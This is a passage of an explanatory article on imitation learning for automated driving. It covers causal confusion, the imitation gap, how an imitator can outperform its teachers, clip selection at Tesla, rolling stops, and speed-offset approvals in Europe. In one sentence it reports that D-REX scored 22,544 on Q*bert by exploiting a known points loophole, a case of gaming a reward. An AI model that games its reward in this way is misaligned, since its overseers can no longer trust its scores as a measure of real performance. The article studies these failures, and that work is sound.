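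Bansal and colleagues encountered this problem with stop signs. ChauffeurNet's input included the car's recent positions, so the network could detect that the human had begun to slow down and continue slowing. A network trained that way might stop for a sign only if the car was already slowing, and so never stop when it was driving by itself. The team removed the past positions from half of the training examples, so the network had to learn when to stop from other cues in the scene. The final version behaved correctly in all 40 tests, 20 with stop signs and 20 without.

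The largest early test of these problems took place in CARLA, a free driving simulator. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) reported the results and introduced a set of tests called NoCrash. The imitator learned from a program that had exact information about its surroundings, obeyed the traffic rules and avoided every obstacle, so bad examples cannot explain the imitator's failures. The imitator had to reach its destination within a time limit using one camera and a reading of its own speed, and any significant collision ended the attempt. It succeeded in the following percentages of attempts.

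| Conditions | No traffic | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town and weather used in training | 97% | 83% | 42% |
| New town and new weather | 90% | 56% | 24% |

On empty roads, the new surroundings lowered the success rate by only seven percentage points. Other road users lowered it far more, and this was the best of the methods that Codevilla and colleagues tested. The system also reacted better to common car models and colours than to rare ones, which suggests that it had learned what particular cars looked like as well as the general rule of not hitting them.

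More data did not solve the problem. Codevilla and colleagues trained the network on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the 10-hour version did best in most of the tests. The extra hours contained much the same driving in the same small town, with few new kinds of event. Changing only the random numbers used in training also changed the success rate by up to 42%. One network tended to run into the car ahead, while an otherwise identical one kept stopping for no reason.

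Causal confusion partly explains why extra data helped so little. While a car waits at a red light, the correct action in almost every frame is to stay stopped. The imitator learned that a stationary car should remain stationary, and sometimes failed to start moving again. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem and found that it caused a larger share of failures as training data grew. They reduced it considerably, but did not eliminate it, by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which made it rely more on the scene.

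### When the human saw something the car could not

A policy can also fail because the car cannot observe what the driver is responding to. Suppose that in 1 of every 100 scenes that look identical to the cameras, the driver hears a siren and pulls over. A perfectly fitted policy without a microphone gives pulling over a probability of 0.01 in all 100 scenes. If it always takes the most likely action, it never pulls over. More demonstrations would only make the 0.01 estimate more precise. This difference between what the human and the policy can observe is called the *imitation gap*.

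*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car driving in fog after learning from people who drove in clear weather. The car copies their speed, although it cannot detect obstacles as far ahead as they could. Its best policy is to slow down, but the recorded drivers had no reason to do that, so the car has no demonstration to copy.

The first experiment isolated the effect in a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The expert always knew where the goal was and went straight to it, while the imitator could see only nearby squares. The imitator needed to search for the goal, but it never learned how because the expert never searched. When both had the same view, whether full or restricted, behaviour cloning quickly reached the best possible score.

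Grislain and colleagues then built a driving test from 9.1-second scenes in Waymo's public collection of recorded traffic. They trained policies on 152,808 scenes, chosen because the recorded car was moving and its path crossed another road user's, and tested them on 44,097 others. Some policies received everything the sensors had recorded. For the rest, the researchers hid all but the nearest few metres, added errors to the car's estimate of its own position, or hid other vehicles at random. They trained each version once by behaviour cloning alone and once with an added reinforcement-learning term that penalised collisions and leaving the road. The table gives the percentage of test scenes in which each policy collided or left the road at least once.

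| What the policy could observe | Collision, cloning alone | Collision, with penalties | Off road, cloning alone | Off road, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Own position, with errors of about 3 m | 22.3 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| A circle of 6 m radius | 23.5 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| A circle of 4 m radius | 24.3 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| A 120° cone, 4 m long | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
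| Other vehicles, each hidden 70% of the time | 23.0 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

The penalties also changed how the cars drove. With a restricted view, policies trained with penalties braked hard when something came into range, while the human drivers, who could see further, had braked earlier and more gently. Hard braking is sensible for a car that cannot see far, and the policy could not have learned it from the recordings alone.

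The driving results are weaker evidence for the imitation gap than the maze results are. Cutting the car's view to a cone about one car length long raised the cloned policy's collision rate by only three percentage points, from 22.2% to 25.2%, so most of the collisions must have had some other cause. With the circular views, the cloned policy left the road less often than it did with the full view. The penalties also reduced collisions by a percentage point when nothing was hidden. Grislain and colleagues point out that even the full view omits sounds a human would hear, which could leave a gap, but penalties for collisions might also help a policy that had no imitation gap. The gap is real, and no amount of ordinary demonstration data will close it, but this experiment does not show how much it matters for a car with good sensors.

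### What has improved

Closed-loop scores in simulation have risen a great deal since 2019. Qu and colleagues collected published results on the CARLA Leaderboard, a set of routes through simulated traffic. Its driving score multiplies the fraction of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. For example, hitting a pedestrian halves the score, and hitting a vehicle multiplies it by 0.6. Codevilla and colleagues' 2019 network completed 14% of the route on average and scored 0.05 out of 1. InterFuser, published in 2023, uses both cameras and laser sensors; it completed 88% and scored 0.76. The two systems differ in many ways, including their sensors, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from better copying.

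Qu and colleagues' own experiment is more informative about distribution shift, because it includes a cloned policy trained on an unusually wide range of situations. They ran 13 poorly or partly trained drivers in CARLA, added random disturbances, and had an expert program label every situation with the action it would have taken. This method follows DAgger but uses other bad drivers in place of the learner. Together with the expert's own driving, these runs produced about 610 hours of data, with many mistakes and the right responses to them. The cloned policy received an accurate top-down view of its surroundings, so perception errors did not affect it.

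On 76 routes, each driven three times, the cloned policy covered 92% of the distance on average and finished 85% of the routes. It rarely lost its way or ran a red light, but it finished only 38.6% of the routes without a collision and hit something about once every two kilometres. Further practice, extra training data and a planner that weighed the risk of collision together raised the share of collision-free routes to 61.8%. Qu and colleagues cite a result from other work, published in 2026, in which plain behaviour cloning covered only 58.6% of the road on average in a different simulator that replayed real traffic scenes.

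Copying errors probably did not cause all of those collisions. The expert program, which had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, had 1,669 collisions of its own in about 280 hours of driving in the training data, or one every ten minutes. Those drives followed different routes in different traffic, so the expert's collision rate can't be compared directly with the clone's. But it does mean that a clone whose training data covers a wide range of mistakes can drive nearly as well as its teacher and still be dangerous, if the teacher is dangerous.

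## How a system that copies drivers can drive better than they do

The ceiling claim's third premise is that nothing in the training makes the policy drive better than the people it copies. Many researchers treat this as part of the definition of imitation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, states that an imitator is "not in general intended to outperform the expert". But designers' intentions don't determine how well a trained policy drives. A policy that copies many people can make fewer errors than any of them, and engineers can choose which people it copies. The computer running it also never gets tired. For now, the policy is assumed to copy accurately, so that these possibilities can be judged separately from the compounding errors described in the previous section.

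### Taking the most common action

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when an imitator can beat every one of its teachers. Suppose $k$ experts face the same kinds of situation, and each recorded situation $x$ comes with the action of one expert picked at random. If expert $i$ takes action $y$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$, a perfectly fitted network gives that action the probability

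$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x).$$

If the network then picks its actions at random with these probabilities, its expected score equals the mean of the experts' scores. At least one expert must do as well or better, so in this idealised setting the ceiling claim holds for a policy that samples.

The result changes if the policy favours its more probable actions. Engineers control this with a number called the temperature, $\tau$. The software usually raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At the amber light where 70 drivers in 100 went through, a temperature of 1 leaves the probability of going through at 0.7. A temperature of 0.25 raises it to 0.97, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature amounts to a vote among the experts. A low-temperature policy beats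 the best expert if, and only if, always taking the most probable action would.

A system can drive better than its teacher even if it copies only one driver. If a driver with ten possible actions picks at random 80% of the time and otherwise picks the right one, the right action has a probability of 0.28 and each wrong one 0.08. An imitator that takes the most probable action is therefore always right.

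To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on games from Lichess, a free chess website, using only players below a chosen rating. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500. The network with a limit of 1,500 did not play better than the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players' mistakes are less varied. In common positions, the moves did become less varied as the limit rose, but three networks are a small sample.

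Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1,000 network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly until one blunder, and other players rarely make the same blunder in the same position. Similarly, many crashes follow a brief lapse in a long stretch of competent driving.

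Chess also shows that the vote doesn't require identical situations. After about 16 moves, most positions in the data occurred only once, so the network had to generalise from similar positions. A driving policy has to do the same, because no two traffic scenes are identical, and the vote is only as good as the network's grouping of scenes. Zhang and colleagues add that their result is evidence only that a model can remove experts' errors, not that it can find solutions an expert could not. A car that improved only by removing errors would not discover a manoeuvre that none of its drivers had shown.

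Steering is similar. If drivers wander 20 centimetres to either side of a sensible line at unrelated moments, a network trained on squared error learns the mean and holds the line more steadily than they did. In the earlier crate example, the same averaging sent the car into the crate because the differences between drivers were deliberate choices.

### When drivers make the same mistake

Suppose 100 recorded drivers come up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, with the same sensor readings each time, and the right action is to wait for a gap. If each driver has a 10% chance of making a mistake, and the mistakes are unrelated, about 90 wait and the rest go wrong in different ways, so an imitator that takes the most common action does the right thing. But if 60 of the 100 squeeze past with too little room, the imitator squeezes past every time.

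| What the 100 drivers do | Errors by the average driver | Errors by an imitator that samples | Errors by an imitator that takes the most common action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 wait, 10 err in ten different ways | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 wait, 60 err in six different ways, ten drivers each | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 40 wait, 60 make the same error | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The middle row shows that frequent errors do no harm as long as they are scattered. In the last row, the imitator is worse than the average driver, and far worse than the 40 who waited.

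Real driving mixes the two kinds of situation. Let $q$ be the share of situations in which 60% of drivers make the same error, and suppose that in all the others each driver errs 10% of the time in unrelated ways. The average driver's error rate is

$$0.6q+0.1(1-q)=0.1+0.5q,$$

while the imitator's is $q$. The imitator therefore makes fewer errors than the average driver when $q$ is below 20%. A careful driver who never picked up the shared error, and errs 10% of the time everywhere, is harder to beat: $q$ has to be below 10%. This arithmetic counts all errors equally, although a rolling stop at an empty junction matters much less than braking late for a child.

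In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the favourable case, in which the experts' errors are independent. They trained a language model on the writing of 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of a large set of invented facts right. The model answered more than 80% of the questions about those facts correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote among them can't be relied on.

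They describe another way to beat one's teachers, which they call skill selection. It works when people supply more of the data in situations they handle well. Imagine one driver from a snowy town who errs 5% of the time on snow and 15% in city traffic, and a city driver with the opposite record. Each errs 10% of the time on an equal mix of the two. If the snow driver supplies 90% of the recordings on snow, an imitator that simply samples errs there at a rate of

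$$0.9\times5\%+0.1\times15\%=6\%.$$

If the city driver supplies 90% of the city recordings, the rate in the city is also 6%, and the imitator beats both drivers without any voting. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because they assumed that every expert faces the same mix of situations.

On the road, however, the drivers who encounter a situation most often can also be less skilled at handling it. Most recordings of cars half a second behind the vehicle in front come from people who habitually drive that close, and those people are poor guides to what to do next.

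### Choosing whom to copy

Tesla responded to the ceiling claim by selecting which driving to copy. In a passage of his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, quoted on Greenspun's blog, Walter Isaacson asks whether a network trained on customers' driving would be only as good as the average human. Dhaval Shroff, who worked on Tesla's Autopilot, said it would not, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human labellers, many in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

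By early 2023, according to the book, the network had analysed 10 million frames of video; Teslarati gives the figure as 10 million clips. The team found that the network did not work well with fewer than a million clips but worked very well after about 1.5 million. Tesla still uses similar terms in *Article 39*, a safety dashboard supporting its application for approval in Europe, which states that the network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans".

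Shroff's reply is correct but limited. Once clips are selected, the ceiling claim applies to the drivers in the chosen clips rather than everyone on the road. Selection can even change the most common action from the wrong one to the right one. In the cyclist example, 60 drivers squeezed past and 40 waited. If graders reject 80% of the clips of squeezing past, and 5% of the good clips by mistake, 12 bad clips and 38 good ones remain. Waiting is now the most common action, so the imitator gets it right every time. But if the graders squeeze past cyclists themselves and reject only 20% of the bad clips, 48 bad clips remain against 38 good ones. The imitator then still squeezes past every time, even though it has learned only from driving that graders approved.

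Graders' standards therefore matter a great deal. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* reports that Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla labellers, some of whom recalled instructions to disregard signs banning U-turns or right turns on red. One told Business Insider that the idea was to "train it to drive like a human would", according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs*. Reuters later investigated the experiences of labellers who reviewed FSD's own driving. At least five said they routinely saw it speeding, and that engineers and managers gave this low priority compared with unusual roads and lighting, The Next Web (2026) reports. These workers' recollections don't show which clips Tesla used to train its planner, but they do suggest that "high quality" need not mean lawful. A five-star Uber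 rating is also a passenger's opinion, and passengers notice a jerky stop more readily than a gap that was slightly too short.

Even a strict grader can judge only what the video shows. The Utah labellers Reuters interviewed worked with footage from the cars' eight external cameras, according to the Star-Telegram. On an empty road, such footage looks the same whether the driver spent four seconds reading a message or watching the road.

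A good outcome can also follow a bad decision. Suppose drivers pass a parked van too fast to stop for someone stepping out from behind it, and somebody does step out once in 10,000 passes. A grader who judges by outcomes would reject one clip and approve 9,999 examples of the same mistake. To reject them all, the grader would have to judge the decision itself and notice the danger even in clips where nothing happened.

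Selection also discards a larger share of rare situations, because people handle these badly more often. If one clip in 100,000 shows a car sliding on ice, and only one driver in five recovers neatly, a million clips contain ten slides and selection keeps only two. The other eight show what a slide looks like from inside the car, but they are no use for plain copying without a better action to go with them. Tesla evidently keeps some of this material, since labellers told Business Insider that they also worked on accidents and near-misses.

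### Letting an algorithm judge the drivers

Grading millions of clips by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to infer quality from the demonstrations themselves. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, cite recordings from electric cars as an example of data from drivers of widely varying and unknown skill. Their method assumes that each demonstrator mixes good and bad behaviour in unknown proportions, and it trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced a given action. If some people brake early for a hazard nine times in ten and others only one time in ten, an early braking action is more likely to have come from the first group. From many such patterns, the method estimates a score for each action and a skill level for each person. The patterns separate two kinds of behaviour but don't show which is good, so an expert has to decide, in principle by judging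 a single example.

The policy then trains in simulation, with the scores as its reward. On standard robot-control tasks, it did about as well as methods trained only on the good demonstrations, even when only 5–15% of each demonstrator's actions were good. Pan and colleagues did not test it on driving. The method also depends on differences between people. If every driver squeezes past cyclists equally often, that action doesn't help identify the driver, so it gets a middling score.

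An older approach asks people to compare demonstrations. In T-REX, a method from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, someone first ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. A network gives each moment a reward, and the rewards in each demonstration add up to a total. For two demonstrations with totals $R_i$ and $R_j$, the modelled probability that $j$ is the better one is

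$$\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}.$$

If two drives have total rewards of 1 and 3, the predicted probability that the second is ranked higher is 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards until the totals agree with the ranking, and reinforcement learning then searches for the behaviour with the highest reward. If the better drives have longer gaps, for example, the reward may rise with the gap, and the policy can then improve on the best drive in the collection.

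Enduro, an Atari racing game, was the closest of these tests to driving. The demonstrations came from a partly trained program whose best score was 84, while T-REX averaged 587. When Brown and colleagues paid people online to rank pairs of demonstrations, 63% to 88% of the comparisons were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. T-REX scored 0 on another game, Hero, where the best demonstration had scored 13,235.

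D-REX needs no human ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) clone the demonstrator, then make the clone act at random more and more often. They rank the resulting runs by assuming that the more random ones are worse. On Enduro, the demonstrator averaged 85.5, and the best demonstration scored 134. The plain clone averaged 83.4, about what the ceiling claim predicts, while D-REX averaged 247.9. The network learns from this ranking that random errors are bad. But a bad habit that the clone has copied faithfully appears most often in the least random runs, so D-REX may reward it.

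Brown and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees an improvement. Let $G$ be the gap between the demonstrator and the best possible policy, $d$ a measure of how far the trained policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's, and $e$ the largest error in the learned reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less, the condition is

$$G>d+\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

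At a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, the last term is 200 times $e$. The better the demonstrator, the smaller $G$ is and the more accurate the reward has to be. The condition for the guarantee is therefore easier to meet when the demonstrators are novices at a video game than when they are drivers who crash once in several hundred thousand miles. Reinforcement learning can also exploit mistakes in a reward. In the game Q*bert, D-REX scored 22,544 by using a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, while the best demonstration scored 850.

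Recent work on driving tends to score the human's path directly. In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found plainly bad examples in NAVSIM, a widely used collection of real driving. One driver in Singapore was on the wrong side of the road, and another in Las Vegas turned left against the lights. Their system, PaIR-Drive, has one branch that copies human paths and another that starts from a human path and tries variations, such as going slower or further left. A simulator scores the variations for safety, progress and comfort, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

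PaIR-Drive raised the average score of the human drivers' own paths from 90.3 to 91.9 out of 100. In the scenes where the humans had scored below 80, the average rose from 50.0 to 60.8, with better lane keeping and fewer traffic-light violations but a less comfortable ride by one measure. Lian and colleagues chose those scenes because the humans had done badly, which left more room for improvement, and the test measured much the same qualities that training had rewarded. As with T-REX and D-REX, the improvement came from the scores rather than from copying, so none of these methods refutes the ceiling claim as it applies to a system trained only to copy.

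### A driver that never looks at a phone

A computer does not get drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Tesla lists "consistent attention" among the reasons for its system's safety, along with the human supervisor who can take over. But the recordings used for training include mistakes people made when their attention lapsed, and a system can learn to copy those mistakes even though it is never distracted itself.

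Suppose a car brakes sharply in front of each of 100 recorded drivers. Eighty are watching the road and start braking between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds later, ten of them in each tenth of a second. The other 20 are looking at their phones and start braking after 2.5 seconds or more. A policy that decides every tenth of a second whether to brake could learn three different things from these recordings.

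If the policy samples its actions, it reproduces the drivers' delays, including the long ones, and so brakes dangerously late one time in five. If it instead takes the most common action and has no information about its own speed or pedals, it brakes after about 1.1 seconds, when half the recorded drivers are braking. Without the phone users in the data, it would brake after 1.0 seconds, so their lapses delay it by only a tenth of a second.

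The third possibility, in which the policy's input shows whether it is already braking, is much worse. Until the policy brakes, the relevant examples are the drivers who haven't braked yet either. At 1.3 seconds there are 30 of them, and only ten brake in the next tenth of a second. The most common action is to carry on, as it was at every earlier step, so the policy doesn't brake until at least 2.5 seconds have passed. It brakes late, like the 20 distracted drivers in its training data, even though the other 80 were attentive. This problem is related to the causal confusion described earlier. A network that plans the next few seconds as a single path can avoid it, because most of the recorded paths include prompt braking.

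Voting can remove lapses because their causes are usually invisible to the car's outward-facing cameras. A phone in the driver's hand or a bad night's sleep doesn't change the scene ahead, so the resulting errors look like random noise. Voting is less effective when lapses are linked to something the cameras can see, such as a long straight road at three in the morning or a queue at a red light. If most drivers in a queue are slow to notice the green light, the policy learns to start slowly. The earlier estimate that drivers were distracted for about half of their driving time suggests that this could happen fairly often, although much distraction doesn't affect the car's movements at the time.

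Removing every lapse would prevent many crashes. In the invented population used earlier, it would roughly halve the crash rate, to that of attentive drivers. But consistency also means that cars running the same network tend to repeat its mistakes. If the network misjudges a particular junction, every car in the fleet may misjudge it day after day, whereas human drivers would make different mistakes there or none.

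Getting below the attentive rate by copying alone is harder. The car's cameras cover every direction at once, and its computer may be able to respond sooner than a person. But in the braking example, none of the 100 drivers braked within 0.6 seconds, so a policy that copies them accurately won't either.

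## When copying common driving habits is wrong and when it is safer

A system that takes the most common action avoids mistakes that differ from driver to driver, but repeats those that most drivers make. A *shared habit* is a way of driving, lawful or not, that most drivers follow in a given situation. Some shared habits are faults, such as rolling through a stop sign. Others make the road safer, such as joining a motorway at the speed of traffic. A system that imitates drivers learns both kinds in the same way, because nothing in a recording marks a habit as good or bad.

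### "Common and incorrect"

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief executive and chief technology officer of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, make the best-known version of this objection. They argue in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that behaviour cloning favours "common & incorrect" driving over "rare & correct" driving because it maximises the probability of the human's path. Their main example is the stop sign, where most drivers slow down without stopping completely.

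The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose 95 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign and five stop, and let $s$ be the probability that the policy gives to stopping. The average loss is

$$-\left[0.95\ln(1-s)+0.05\ln s\right].$$

The loss is smallest, at about 0.20, when the policy stops 5% of the time ($s=0.05$). A policy that stops 95% of the time has a loss of 2.85, about 14 times as high. Behaviour cloning would therefore train good behaviour out of a policy that started with it. If the car always takes the most likely action after this training, it never stops.

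Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also mention reckless drivers and rude drivers who cut into queues. These examples are weaker because most people wait their turn, and a policy that copies the most common action would too. But drivers who mean to wait join the back of the queue, so many of the drivers alongside its front are about to cut in. A policy that ends up there has mostly their driving to copy.

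Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells a competing design that combines several separate systems with a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which define, for example, a safe following distance. The same presentation compares Mobileye's chances of success with those of Tesla and Waymo. The point about stop signs still follows from the loss function, but it doesn't show that hand-written formulas are the only remedy.

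In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) ask how fast a car should drive along a residential street lined with parked vehicles. Driving slowly protects a child who runs out but delays the traffic behind. They want this trade-off to be transparent so that regulators can have a say in it. A pure imitator would instead copy the speeds chosen by the drivers in its training data.

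Companies that build end-to-end systems reply that they choose which human driving to train on. Tesla selects good clips from customers' cars and also employs trained operators to record what it calls "Golden Manual" driving. The operators have driven about 2 million miles this way in Europe, twice the distance Tesla has covered there to validate the system. Tesla can tell these operators to stop fully at every stop sign. It also says a good understanding of traffic rules is one of the "natural emergent properties" of learning from high-quality driving.

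Mobileye responds that the "glue code", the hand-written rules that end-to-end systems were supposed to eliminate, has only "shifted to offline". Engineers still need rules, but now use them to prepare the training data. These rules would have to be strict. In the example above, graders who kept all five full stops would have to reject at least 91 of the 95 rolling stops to make full stops the most common action. Engineers could instead count each full stop more than 19 times in training. Both methods are feasible for stop signs, which are easy to find in recordings, but someone has to notice each bad habit first.

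Adding rewards to training is another way to avoid copying common mistakes. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept that this can work for language models, where human ratings help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Tesla's training now includes a reinforcement-learning stage, so their objection applies much more strongly to plain behaviour cloning than to Tesla's current system.

### Rolling stops

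Isaacson writes in his biography of Musk that more than 95% of human drivers roll slowly through stop signs. He doesn't explain how anyone measured this, and the figure must vary a great deal between junctions, because crossing traffic forces people to stop whatever their habits are. But even if the figure were only 60%, rolling would still be the most common action.

Tesla's first public trouble with rolling stops came from a feature its engineers had written, not from imitation. The feature let a car pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour, but only if the roads at the junction had limits of 30 miles per hour or less, visibility was good, and the system detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a recall of 53,822 cars running a test version of FSD. Tesla said it knew of no crashes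 or injuries caused by the feature. Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta* attributes the feature's removal to NHTSA.

The engineers had deliberately copied a common habit and added explicit conditions meant to make it safe. The regulator could read those conditions and object, and Tesla could disable the feature with a software update. A habit a neural network has learned from video is harder to remove because there is no line of code to delete. Engineers have to change the training or add a rule that overrides the network, then test whether the car now stops.

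Isaacson writes that the same question came up again with the neural network that later replaced the hand-written planner. According to him, the head of the federal safety agency said it was studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to roll through stop signs as humans do. This case differs from the 2022 recall, which involved behaviour Tesla had chosen to program, because most of the examples available for the network showed drivers rolling through.

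Tesla's tests in six European cities in 2025 give some idea of how a later version behaved at stop signs. To pass, the car had to detect the sign, stop completely and give way. It passed 2,516 of 2,707 attempts, or 92.9%. That was one of the lowest scores among the 24 types of situation tested; at pedestrian crossings, the car passed 99.7% of attempts. Still, if it had reproduced the habit Isaacson describes, it would have stopped at very few of the signs.

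The true rate of complete stops could be lower than 92.9%, which would weaken the comparison. Tesla counted a failure only when the safety driver took over to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic offence, and some safety drivers might not have intervened when the car rolled slowly past an empty junction. Tesla adds that none of the failures was critical to safety.

A rolling stop at an empty junction is rarely dangerous. At 5.6 miles per hour, a car moves 2.5 metres every second and can stop quickly. A full stop helps when the junction only looks empty. Two more seconds of looking might reveal a cyclist who was behind a parked van, and a system that misses the cyclist at first has more time to correct its mistake. The 2022 feature depended on the system correctly detecting that nobody was there, and a full stop helps to check that judgement.

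### Driving at the speed of the traffic

Speeding is a harder case because other drivers' speeds affect which speed is safest. An Electrek opinion piece makes the usual argument for matching traffic: "Nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone" when everyone else is driving at 60. In North America, Tesla's system bases its speed on the speed limit, the surrounding traffic and a driver profile, according to the release notes copied in Teslascope's *Update Rollout*. The profiles range from Sloth to Mad Max.

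In Europe, Tesla asked regulators for five exemptions from the rules on driver assistance. The fifth would let the system match the speed of traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". Tesla supported the request with an analysis, Study 8, of 708 randomly selected samples from its engineering cars in Europe. It excluded samples in which the car or the traffic was moving at less than 25 km/h, leaving 680. In 668 of these, or 98%, the car was travelling at or below the median speed of the surrounding vehicles. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

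Tesla included only moments when the car was already above the limit it had detected, another vehicle was travelling in the same direction, and the system had raised its own maximum speed. The study therefore can't show how often the car speeds, or what it does on an empty road. Tesla concludes that the function corrects for speed limits the system has misread. But the analysis compares the car's speed with the traffic and not with the actual limit, so it can't distinguish a misread sign from a correctly read one that everybody was ignoring. The results show that the car followed the shared habit closely, but not that the habit was safe.

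The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), the approved system could adapt its speed to other traffic when the detected limit was uncertain or inaccurate. Drivers could also set a *speed offset* that let the car exceed the detected limit by up to 50%. Tesla argued that drivers needed this flexibility when the car misread a limit, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic.

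At the maximum offset, the system could drive at up to 120 km/h on a road with an 80 km/h limit. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so once the brakes were on, the car would need 2.25 times as far to stop at 120 km/h as at 80. Traficom accepted that the car would not necessarily use the whole margin, but pointed out that the setting also allowed deliberate speeding. "Speeding is very common in Finland", said its specialist Jukka Juhola, who expected it might be common with the system too.

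Other countries had similar concerns. Sweden was considering its position in June, while Estonia approved the system because the driver remained responsible, according to Claims Journal (2026). In September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, called on the EU to reject both speed functions. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) sets out its legal objection. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports a road test that raised the same concern.

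Tesla then conceded much of this. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a smaller offset at Tesla's request. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Germany had made its support for EU-wide approval conditional on the 10% cap and a new name for the system, which is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Where the limit is 80 km/h, the maximum is now 88 km/h, and the braking distance at that speed is 21% longer than at the limit.

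Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, as EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports. The EU as a whole had not decided by early December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote, in which Tesla needs the support of at least 15 member states. So far, Tesla has permission in some countries to exceed detected speed limits, but only if the driver opts in, and by a much smaller margin.

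In the United States, NHTSA opened a review on 9 October 2026 of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) for the petition, DP26010, lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles and no crashes or injuries. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition and investigate further or deny it.

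Even if the videos show what the petitioner says, they won't show the cause. The cars might have learned to follow other drivers who ignore the lower limit. They might equally have missed a sign or had the wrong hours for the school zone. In Tesla's European testing, the car passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests with a safety driver on board, but the roads and signs were different. Estonia accepted the system because a human driver remains responsible for its speed, but that reason would not apply to a robotaxi.

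### Why predictable driving can be safer

People rely on drivers to do what drivers usually do. A pedestrian checks whether a car is slowing, and a driver in a queue starts to move when the car ahead does. An automated car that obeys every rule can still cause trouble if it does something nobody expects.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour, with the second car one second, or 15 metres, behind the first. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 15 metres for every second the second driver takes to react. When the lights ahead turn red, that driver expects the first car to brake and might react in 0.8 seconds, which leaves 3 metres to spare. If the first car brakes on an open road for no visible reason, the driver might need 1.5 seconds, and the cars collide. The second driver was following too closely and would probably be to blame, but the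 unexpected braking still helped cause the crash.

Crash reports are consistent with this. *Traffic Accidents with Autonomous Vehicles* (Petrović, Mijailović and Pešić, 2020) compared crashes in California involving automated test cars with crashes involving ordinary cars. Rear-end collisions made up nearly two-thirds of the automated-car crashes and less than a third of the ordinary-car crashes. In most of the rear-end collisions involving an automated car, another driver had hit it from behind.

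However, being hit from behind can account for a larger share of automated cars' crashes even if they are hit no more often than human-driven cars. Suppose human-driven cars have ten crashes over some distance, and in two of them another vehicle hits them from behind. If automated cars are hit from behind equally often over the same distance but have only two other crashes, they have four crashes in all. That is 60% fewer crashes, but being hit from behind accounts for 50% of them instead of 20%. The Californian comparison is consistent with automated cars braking unexpectedly, but also with their being hit at an ordinary rate and rarely running into anything themselves. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing how often each kind of car is hit from behind per mile on similar roads.

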